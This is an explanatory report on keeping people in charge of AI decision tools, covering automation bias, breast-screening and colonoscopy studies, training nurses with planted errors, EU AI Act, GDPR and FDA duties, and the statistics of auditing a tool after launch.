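| Highly suspicious, after a radiologist saw nothing | 2,233 | Accepted 1,077 alerts, recalled 541 women and found 204 cancers |

The radiologists and the software missed different cancers. According to Eisemann and colleagues, the radiologists would have missed the 204 cancers without the alerts, while the software rated as normal 20 cancers that the radiologists found. Nobody yet knows how many cancers both missed. Showing advice only when the software disagrees with the radiologist therefore suits the suspicious scans. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and the radiologist had formed an opinion before each alert.

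The harder decision is whether the software should clear the "normal" scans by itself. That would have spared 1,885 women a needless recall and cut the radiologists' reading by more than half, but it would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers they found. Among these scans, the radiologists raised 94 false alarms for every cancer they found, compared with about six across all scans.

Automatic clearing might have missed more than 20 cancers. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag and spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that had it, compared with 30 seconds on scans the software had not classified. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist used the software to report the scan, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had rated normal, nearly twice the rate in the group that used it. At that rate, automatic clearing would have missed about 36 cancers. The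 numbers are small, and radiologists chose when to use the software, so the tag may not explain the difference.

A cautious programme could have one radiologist read the "normal" scans and two read the rest. Overall, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.7 in the comparison group, and the AI group had slightly fewer recalls. More than half of the extra cancers were at the earliest stage, and some of those might never have caused harm.

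AI could also replace the second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, in a simulation, using Google's software this way cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. But when the researchers ran the software at new sites, its cut-off for suspicious scans needed adjusting, so a programme can't simply copy another's settings.

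### Whether to remove the human

Emanuel and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue that AI alone is likely to do better than doctors, with or without AI, at cognitive tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests. They expect that doctors who correct the AI will make its results worse. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports one of their main examples, in which GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on diagnostic cases and physicians using it scored 76%.

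People have understandable reasons for overriding a better tool. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that they want to contribute, especially when they are responsible for the result, and that they underestimate how accurate the tool is.

But a better procedure can recover much of the loss. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the experiment with GPT-4, and their physicians averaged 85% or 82%, depending on the procedure, compared with 87% for the AI alone. Their physicians also had more experience with chatbots, which may explain part of the improvement. The trial provides no evidence that physicians improved on the AI's score.

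The argument for AI alone also relies mostly on written or simulated cases, in which somebody has already collected the facts. Without a doctor, patients would have to supply those facts themselves, and in the study by Bean and colleagues, a chatbot lost most of its accuracy when lay people conversed with it. Two of the essay's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, according to epocrates, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to want evidence from real patients.

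Keeping a person in the process can give false reassurance. AHRQ, a US health research agency, warns that this arrangement relies on people to review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. In Catalonia, a program called RisCanvi rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, and officials can confirm or change each rating. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates high-risk go on to reoffend. Most of the ratings may well be right, but such frequent agreement is weak evidence that officials have checked them.

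The best practical reason to keep a person involved in decisions is that some cases differ from anything in the tool's training data. For example, a person can notice that a scar, not a growth, has distorted a scan. This requires time and knowledge, so it is a reason to send unusual cases to an expert, not to have a novice approve every case.

Accountability is another reason for human oversight, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. However, a nurse who has 20 seconds per case and no way to check the tool can take the blame for an error she had no real chance to prevent. The managers who chose the tool, its cut-off and her workload had more control over the result, and should answer for it whether or not she clicks "confirm".

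People also need a way to contest a decision. Robert Dillon's objections to the face match failed because he made them to an investigator who had already made up his mind. A useful appeal goes to someone who did not make the original decision and can consider new facts and change the result. Offering appeals doesn't require a person to approve every output. But appeals can't correct every kind of error. A woman whose cancer the software has missed has no reason to complain, so a programme that lets software clear scans has to look for those women itself.

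## Training users

A nurse who has the final say over an AI tool for checking skin photos can learn four things before she starts using it: how to recognise a melanoma, what the tool's "refer" result means, how to spot the kinds of photos it often gets wrong, and how AI works in general and why it makes mistakes. General AI courses are probably the easiest to buy, but the evidence that they help people catch errors is weak.

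### Knowledge of the subject

Experiments with programmers and radiologists suggest that people who know the subject catch more errors. But these experiments compared people who already differed in experience, so they don't show how much a course would help. A short lesson doesn't seem to be enough. The lay people in the study by Xu and colleagues had one on melanoma, and wrong advice still misled them.

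People who learn a subject while using an AI tool may also learn its errors. Vicente et al. (2025) used a task similar to the cell-image task in Vicente and Matute's tests of warnings. After the AI's help stopped, people who had used it still made more mistakes on the type of sample it got wrong than people who had never had it. Trainees should therefore learn to judge lesions from biopsy results, not from the software's output.

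### What the output means

A single page can cover most of what a user needs to interpret an output: what a "refer" result predicts, which patients it applies to, and how many of 100 such results are right at this practice. The trainer should then ask the nurses to explain the page in their own words, since even physicians get predictive values wrong.

Asking people to think about how much they trust a tool does not replace giving them facts on which to base that trust. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports on physicians who were asked to calibrate their trust in an AI's lists of possible diagnoses, but were given no information to help them do so. They diagnosed no more accurately than the other physicians, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

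### Where this tool fails

In the invented test of a skin tool, teaching nurses to look out for hair could recover more cases than telling them to be careful. People often fail to work out such patterns on their own. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which only half the participants could accurately say what kinds of cases a simulated AI handled much worse or much better than people. A trainer should therefore find the pattern in past cases and tell users what it is.

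Showing people a tool's weaknesses can also discourage them from using it. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested a form of training called debugging, in which people used an AI system's explanations to look for its faults. Those who saw its weaknesses early underestimated it and relied on it less. Mistrust may be slow to fade. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that five examples in which an AI's stated confidence was misleading had a long-term effect on trust. Training should therefore also include cases the tool gets right.

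### General AI literacy

AI-literacy courses can change what people know about AI and how they rate their own knowledge. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model being trained rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both sets of materials discussed AI's limitations.

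*Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) tested knowledge directly and found that static pages sometimes taught as well as interactive simulations. On one topic, average scores for identifying the problem rose from 0.37 to 0.70 with static pages and from 0.46 to 0.65 with simulations. These results don't show that people would catch more of a tool's errors.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people with little chatbot experience rank items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, first alone and then with GPT-4o. Everyone watched a video about AI and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. One group then learned ways to counter sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism, while the other learned general prompting tips.

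After the training on sycophancy, the chatbot was much less likely to repeat a user's wrong choice at the same rank. It still included the wrong choices about as often, and users' final rankings did not improve. The experiment was small and every participant had some training, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

Other evidence is mixed. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites research by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy even after specific training. Guessing would have scored 50% if half the outputs were wrong. However, *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* found that students with a better understanding of AI were more likely to double-check its output, although both measures were self-reported.

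### Trained physicians still follow errors

The best-known trial of AI-trained users is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., NEJM AI, 2026). The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ordinary medical resources. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

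On a reasoning score like the one in the traffic-light trial, physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors didn't affect scores on the three cases with sound recommendations, they lowered scores on the other cases by about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

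The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but it can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 25. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan, also had no untrained group.

The comparison group received good advice on every case, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the missing benefit of right advice. A physician who ignored every planted error and relied on her own knowledge might still have scored lower than a colleague helped by ChatGPT's correct advice.

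Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information from a human colleague does similar harm. If so, the trial provides little evidence about AI in particular, and "automation bias" may be the wrong name for what happened. The objection fits the Greek marking experiment, in which misleading marks led teachers into error whether they were labelled "AI" or "colleague". The errors are still just as dangerous, though, and one tool can give the same wrong advice to every doctor in a hospital. Training may also work better alongside a good display, since Qazi and colleagues later improved trained physicians' scores with a traffic-light display.

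### AI literacy and overconfidence

Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reported that AI raises people's scores but distorts their judgement of how well they have done, and that people with more technical knowledge of AI judge themselves less accurately. This news report covers research by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, which was later published in *Computers in Human Behavior* as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

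In the first experiment, 246 Americans used ChatGPT on 20 reasoning questions from the law-school admission test. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. The second experiment offered a bonus for an accurate estimate and added a group without AI.

| Second experiment | Questions right, out of 20 | People's own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
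| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Dolan doesn't mention that people overestimated their scores by almost four points whether or not they used ChatGPT. The claim that AI makes people worse at judging their overall score therefore rests mainly on the first experiment, which had to take its comparison group from an older study.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both experiments, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Fernandes and colleagues point out that the AI literacy scores were self-reported. People who think well of themselves in general will probably claim both to understand AI and to have answered most of the questions correctly. The result is a good reason not to accept a self-rating as proof of competence, but it doesn't show that an AI course makes people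 overconfident.

Two attempts to improve people's self-assessment had limited success. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a tutorial helped people who overestimated themselves rely on an AI system more appropriately, but it had the opposite effect on people who underestimated themselves, with no significant gain overall. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people who received feedback about their own thinking handed less of the work to an AI assistant, but predicted their test scores no more accurately than other groups did. A trainer should therefore tell each person which way they err, because a warning against overconfidence in the AI is bad advice for somebody who already rejects too much of its advice.

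### Practice with planted errors

Users seem to learn more from experiencing a tool's errors than from hearing about them. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, cites 2008 research by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only been told about them.

Learners need some knowledge of the subject before such practice is useful. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how susceptible 111 junior medical students were to wrong explanations, but did not try to train them. The students answered 25 exam questions with no explanation, a correct AI-generated explanation or a misleading one. Solan (2026) reports the results in *Study: AI misinformation "significantly" lowers diagnostic accuracy*.

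| Explanation | Right answers | Wrong answers that matched the planted error | Average confidence (3-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 25% | 1.42 |
| Correct | 23% | 30% | 1.90 |
| Misleading | 9% | 70% | 1.92 |

These figures imply that students chose the planted answer 64% of the time with a misleading explanation and about 20% of the time with none. However, a score of 21% is roughly what guessing among five options would achieve, so the students knew very little that could help them resist a wrong explanation. It is also strange that misleading explanations were so persuasive when correct ones hardly helped. Teng and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations harm such students more than right ones help them. The study needs to be repeated with questions the students have some chance of answering to test that conclusion.

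*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of a practical exercise with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on AI's abilities and limitations, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy hadn't changed. Students could apparently tell that the chatbot had influenced them, but not whether it had made their answers more accurate.

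The pilot measured the chatbot's effect on students who had already heard the lecture, so it can't show whether the lecture helped. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such practice with a teacher-led discussion, which makes sense because the 26 students needed someone to tell them that their first answers had been right. *Perceived and demonstrated generative AI literacy in engineering problem solving* recommends giving students tasks with plausible but flawed outputs, and grading them on how well they check the outputs as well as on their final answers.

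Learners can also practice on cases where the tool is right, if the trainer asks a question that the tool's answer doesn't settle. In Trattner's example, an assistant correctly says that a trial on trained athletes can't show whether a sports drink helps people who seldom exercise. The learner then has to pick which change to the trial would alter that conclusion, and can't copy the answer from the assistant. This method is still only a proposal, supported by simulations.

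### Whether the benefit lasts or carries over

None of these studies shows that practice with a tool's errors still protects people months later, and research on judging false claims gives some reason to doubt that it does. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged claims better while an AI chatbot helped them, but their unaided accuracy on new items fell over four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so the chatbot may not have caused the fall.

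The benefits of training against misinformation usually fade within weeks or months, according to Trattner's summary of the research. But general rules for assessing claims about medical treatments still helped people a year after they learned them from school lessons or a podcast.

General rules should also carry over to other tools better than facts about one tool do. A nurse who has learned to ask how common cancer is among the people tested can do so with any tool that checks for cancer. Knowing that one product fails on hairy skin won't help her judge a competing product, and may mislead her once the first product is updated. But people seldom notice unprompted that a new case calls for a rule they know, so users still need some practice with each new tool and after each major update.

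### A sample session

A practice could train its nurses on the skin tool in about an hour, using ten real lesions with biopsy results. The nurses would see the tool's actual advice for each lesion, including three that it got wrong.

1. The trainer explains what "refer" and "don't refer" mean and how often each is right locally. She also says that hair often misleads the tool, and that the session contains more errors than normal work does.
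2. For each lesion, the nurse records her own judgement, sees the tool's advice, and makes a final decision with a short reason.
3. She immediately learns the biopsy result, whether the tool was right, and what in the photo could have revealed an error.
4. The first two cases are ones the tool gets right, so that the nurse doesn't begin by writing it off. Two of the three errors involve hair. So does one correct case, because otherwise she might learn to reject every hairy photo.
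5. At the end, she estimates how many errors she caught and compares this with the true number.

To pass, a nurse has to catch at least two of the three errors and accept at least six of the seven correct recommendations. Without the second condition, she could pass by rejecting everything.

One session, with three errors to catch, is too short to certify anyone. A nurse who catches 20% of errors in the long run would still catch at least two of the three about 10% of the time, while one who catches 60% would catch fewer than two about 35% of the time. Three sessions with different cases would contain nine errors. If passing required catching at least five, the weaker nurse would pass about 2% of the time and the better one about 73%. Holding the third session a few months later would also show whether the training had lasted.

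This kind of session suits people who can learn to recognize the errors. A patient with a mole won't learn to diagnose moles from ten photos, so the most useful thing to teach him is which symptoms mean he should see a doctor regardless of the app's result.

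## Legal duties and checks after launch

A practice that uses an AI skin tool may be legally required to train its nurses to use it and to keep checking the tool after they start. In the European Union, most of these duties come from the AI Act, which divides them between the provider, which develops the tool or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses it.

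### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act's strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as marking students' work, estimating whether someone will reoffend and helping judges research the law. Annex I covers AI in products that already need outside approval under other laws, including many medical devices.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) therefore postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

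| Duty | Who has it | What they must do | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Provider and deployer | Take measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Already applies |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | State the tool's purpose, accuracy, limits and risks | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Mainly the provider | Make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the tool | December 2027 or August 2028 |
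| Use and monitoring (Article 26) | Deployer | Appoint competent overseers, watch for risks, keep logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the current text on instructions, which is close to the five questions to ask of any output. The provider must state the tool's tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. "When appropriate", it must also report performance for particular groups of people. A buyer can reasonably ask a supplier for this information now. But the list doesn't include how often users catch the tool's errors, so the buyer still has to test that.

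The AI Act's oversight rule, shown on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, names automation bias and requires the provider to supply the tool in a way that enables its overseers to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is enough, and argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes of the bias in the tool's design and the user's working conditions. Vicente and Matute's experiments support the doubt about awareness, since most participants knew that their AI made mistakes and still followed many of them.

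The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists more practical duties for deployers. The people who oversee the tool must have the competence, training, authority and support to do so. If a deployer has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the tool and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for many purposes. A school may have to wait up to four years to learn whether a risk label was right, so it should keep its own record for longer, as far as privacy law allows.

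When police search recorded images, Article 26 forbids any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person if it is based solely on a face match. That wouldn't necessarily have protected Robert Dillon, because the police also had a witness who picked him from a line-up. Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but national or EU law can exempt the police.

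The amendments weakened the duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they have to support its development but need not guarantee any particular level. This may be a small loss, since general AI courses seem to do little to help people catch errors. A practice could probably meet the duty with a session on its own tool, which would be more useful than a general course.

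The Act has two gaps that affect the people most likely to misread a tool. First, its definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. When a man uses an app to check his own mole at home, the app's provider has duties, but there is no deployer to train him or monitor his decisions. Second, the high-risk rules don't apply to tools that providers put on the market before the relevant start date, unless the design later changes significantly. If those older tools are intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

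### Decisions without a person, and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. A separate directive sets a similar limit for police and criminal courts.

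An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having somebody click "confirm". European regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By that reasoning, a company that sells risk scores may be responsible under Article 22 even if its customers employ people to read them. The AI Act amendments don't change the GDPR, although the European Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025.

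The AI Act adds a right to an explanation. A person whom a decision seriously affects can ask the deployer what role a high-risk Annex III tool played and what the main elements of the decision were, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the amendments didn't change that date. But the article that defines which tools are high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, so a deployer might argue that nobody can use the right before then.

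In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. Telling someone "The system assessed your application" wouldn't do that. But a student who learns that the software counted her reference list as AI-written prose can point out the mistake.

### What the FDA expects of medical software

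In the United States, the FDA regulates software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device unless it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance isn't binding, but the criteria are law. To escape regulation, software must:

1. not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart trace;
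2. work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines;
3. support or give recommendations to a health professional;
4. enable the professional to review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The nurses' skin tool fails the first criterion because it analyses photos. The fourth criterion is meant to prevent overreliance. The FDA considers that tools for urgent decisions can't meet it, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review their output. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules on software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems from ordinary records, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within 24 hours.

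A developer can meet the fourth criterion largely by supplying information, such as a plain description of the data, the method and the test results. The FDA says that "in some cases" developers may need to test whether users can use this information. So a tool can avoid regulation even if no one has measured how many of its errors doctors catch. In the trials by Qazi and colleagues, physicians had plenty of time to question ChatGPT's recommendations, but errors planted in them still lowered the physicians' scores.

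Software that gives recommendations to patients or carers is a device, even if the same software for doctors would not be. That seems right, because patients are less able to review the reasons behind a recommendation. The FDA may not have checked every such product, because it has chosen not to enforce its requirements for some kinds of low-risk software. The rules also depend on a product's intended use, so a general chatbot may fall outside them even though many people ask it about their symptoms.

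The guidance refers developers of patient tools to several older policies. On 7 January, the FDA withdrew one of these, the policy on clinical evaluation, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

### Whether required oversight protects anyone

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. All of them relied on people to oversee algorithms effectively, but Green concluded from the research that people mostly can't.

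If he is right, the requirement makes a flawed tool look acceptable. An agency can adopt an unreliable risk score on the grounds that an official will check every case. If the score leads to a wrongful detention, the agency and the supplier can blame the official. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, makes a similar complaint: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

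Green would make the institution responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Oversight can be tested like any other safeguard. For example, before counting the nurses' checks as a safeguard, a regulator could require evidence that they make results more accurate than the skin tool alone. It would help if the technical standards under the AI Act drew on research into automation bias and held both providers and deployers to account, as Laux and Ruschemeier propose.

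This reply accepts much of Green's argument, since he also wants evidence that the overseers can do their job. Testing them works best where somebody eventually learns the right answer, as with a biopsy, and much less well for a judge's decision to detain someone. Testing also can't settle whether an agency should be scoring people at all. A court or a welfare office therefore still needs Green's public review, but a clinic buying a skin tool could do without it if the nurses pass the test and keep passing it.

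### How to monitor a tool in use

A test before launch covers a few dozen or a few hundred cases, with users who know they are being observed. The following steps show whether the results also apply in ordinary work.

1. Record the tool's advice and the user's decision separately, with the time, the version of the software and, later, the true answer. If the practice stores only the final decision, it can't tell afterwards whether the nurse followed the tool or overruled it.

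2. Track how often each group of users accepts the advice, for example new and experienced nurses, or day and night shifts. A rise from 93% to 98% could mean that the tool has improved or that people have stopped checking, so it is a reason to look at cases and not a verdict. The practice should do the same for groups of patients.

3. Audit accepted advice as well as rejected advice. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides, which is sensible, but most of the harm from overreliance is in the cases that nobody overrode. The auditor should judge each case without seeing what the tool or the nurse decided.

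4. Insert known errors. Airports do this with X-ray scanners, by adding an image of a weapon to a real bag and telling the screener straight away. A practice can add old photos with biopsy results to the nurses' queue, some with wrong advice and some with right advice. It should never alter the advice on a real patient. Staff should know that test cases exist, the software should reveal each one as soon as the nurse decides, and no letter or appointment should ever result from one.

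5. Give users and patients an easy way to report a suspected error, and send appeals to someone who didn't make the original decision. Every report should go into the same record as the audits. Few reports may only mean that people don't notice the errors.

6. Decide in advance what will suspend the tool, who can order it and what staff will do instead. Reasonable triggers include serious harm that the tool helped to cause, accuracy below the break-even point, a change to the software that the supplier didn't announce, and missing logs.

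For the third step, suppose the nurses see 2,000 lesions, and they and the tool perform as they did in the test. The tool is right on 1,700 lesions and wrong on 300.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses accepted it | 1,615 | 240 | 1,855 |
| Nurses rejected it | 85 | 60 | 145 |

The practice audits all 145 rejections and a random 200 of the 1,855 acceptances. It finds 60 wrong recommendations among the rejections and about 26 in the sample of acceptances, which scales up to about 241 across all the acceptances. The nurses therefore caught about 60 of 301 wrong recommendations, or 20%, though with a sample of this size the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 28%. A manager who added the raw counts without scaling up the sample would wrongly conclude that the nurses had caught 60 of 86, or 70%.

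### How much a clean audit proves

Sometimes an audit finds no errors at all. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean audit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3 ÷ *n*

| Cases audited, all clean | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
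|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

If the practice checks 300 cases and finds no errors, it can support a claim that the error rate is under 1%. One error among the 300 would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and the practice would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring it back under 1%.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses this rule to work out when people can safely stop checking an AI's drafts. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it means losing 600 minutes later. Checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Showing that the rate is that low requires checking 352 drafts and finding no errors.

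The rule works only if the cases are independent and the auditor picks them at random. Three hundred photos of 100 patients contain less information than 300 photos of different patients. The result also applies only to the whole group. If 30 of the 300 patients had dark skin, the audit shows only that the error rate for patients with dark skin is below 9.5%.

A tool can have a low overall error rate and still miss many cases of a rare disease. If one lesion in 100 is a melanoma, software that missed half the melanomas but made no other errors would be wrong about 0.5% of the time, and would have about a 22% chance of making no errors in a 300-case audit. The practice should therefore audit confirmed melanomas separately. If the tool correctly referred 30 in a row, that would show that it misses fewer than about one in ten.

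Requiring a clean audit to keep a tool is also too strict. Even a tool that errs only once in 1,000 cases would fail a 300-case audit about a quarter of the time. If the practice can tolerate a 1% error rate, it should expect about three errors in 300 cases. At that rate, an audit would find seven or more errors only about 3% of the time, so seven is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. It is less suitable as a trigger for automatic suspension, because the chance of at least one false alarm over 12 monthly audits is about one in three.

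### How tools, patients and users change

All these results can go out of date. A supplier may replace the model behind a tool, and the new model may fail on different kinds of photo from those the nurses have learned to watch for. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe any changes the provider planned in advance. After a significant update, the practice should restart its audit count and repeat the test with users.

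A more accurate model may help less than expected, because people check a tool less when they trust it more. Suppose a tool improves from 85% to 95% accuracy. If nurses caught 60% of the old version's errors, six wrong recommendations in every 100 got past them. If they stop checking the new version, five in every 100 will get past them.

Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer that checked drafts written by another AI. When he told the reviewer that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft than when he gave it the true rate. The share of drafts in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%. An AI reviewer is only a rough guide to human behaviour, but an organisation that exaggerates the accuracy of a tool's new version to its staff is taking the same risk.

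New patients can also change how often the tool is right. If a practice starts using a tool on everybody instead of only people with a worrying spot, the base rate falls and a larger share of the flags are false. The practice can detect this change early by tracking the share of cases flagged, which doesn't require waiting for biopsy results. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 26% of people when a fifth of them have the condition, but 11% when only 1% do.

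#### Whether users lose their own skill

Some evidence from medicine now supports Bainbridge's warning that unused skills decay. In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of these procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

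The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, particularly because the comparison left out everyone examined with the AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

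A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
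|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The inexperienced doctors' apparent lasting gain, to 36.3%, almost disappears when the analysis accounts for differences between individual doctors. Three of the seven had started with below-average rates and did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, which raised the group's figure. For the experienced doctors, a fall to about 23% would be within the margin of error. The trial therefore makes a large loss of skill less likely but does not rule out a moderate one.

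Trainees could even perform better after learning with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors.

Because the evidence is so mixed, an organisation has to test its own staff. Twice a year, the practice could test its nurses without the tool on a set of lesions with known answers, and compare their scores with those from before launch. If the scores fall, the nurses need regular work without the tool. Otherwise the practice may be unable to suspend the tool safely when it has to, because nobody there can do the job without it.
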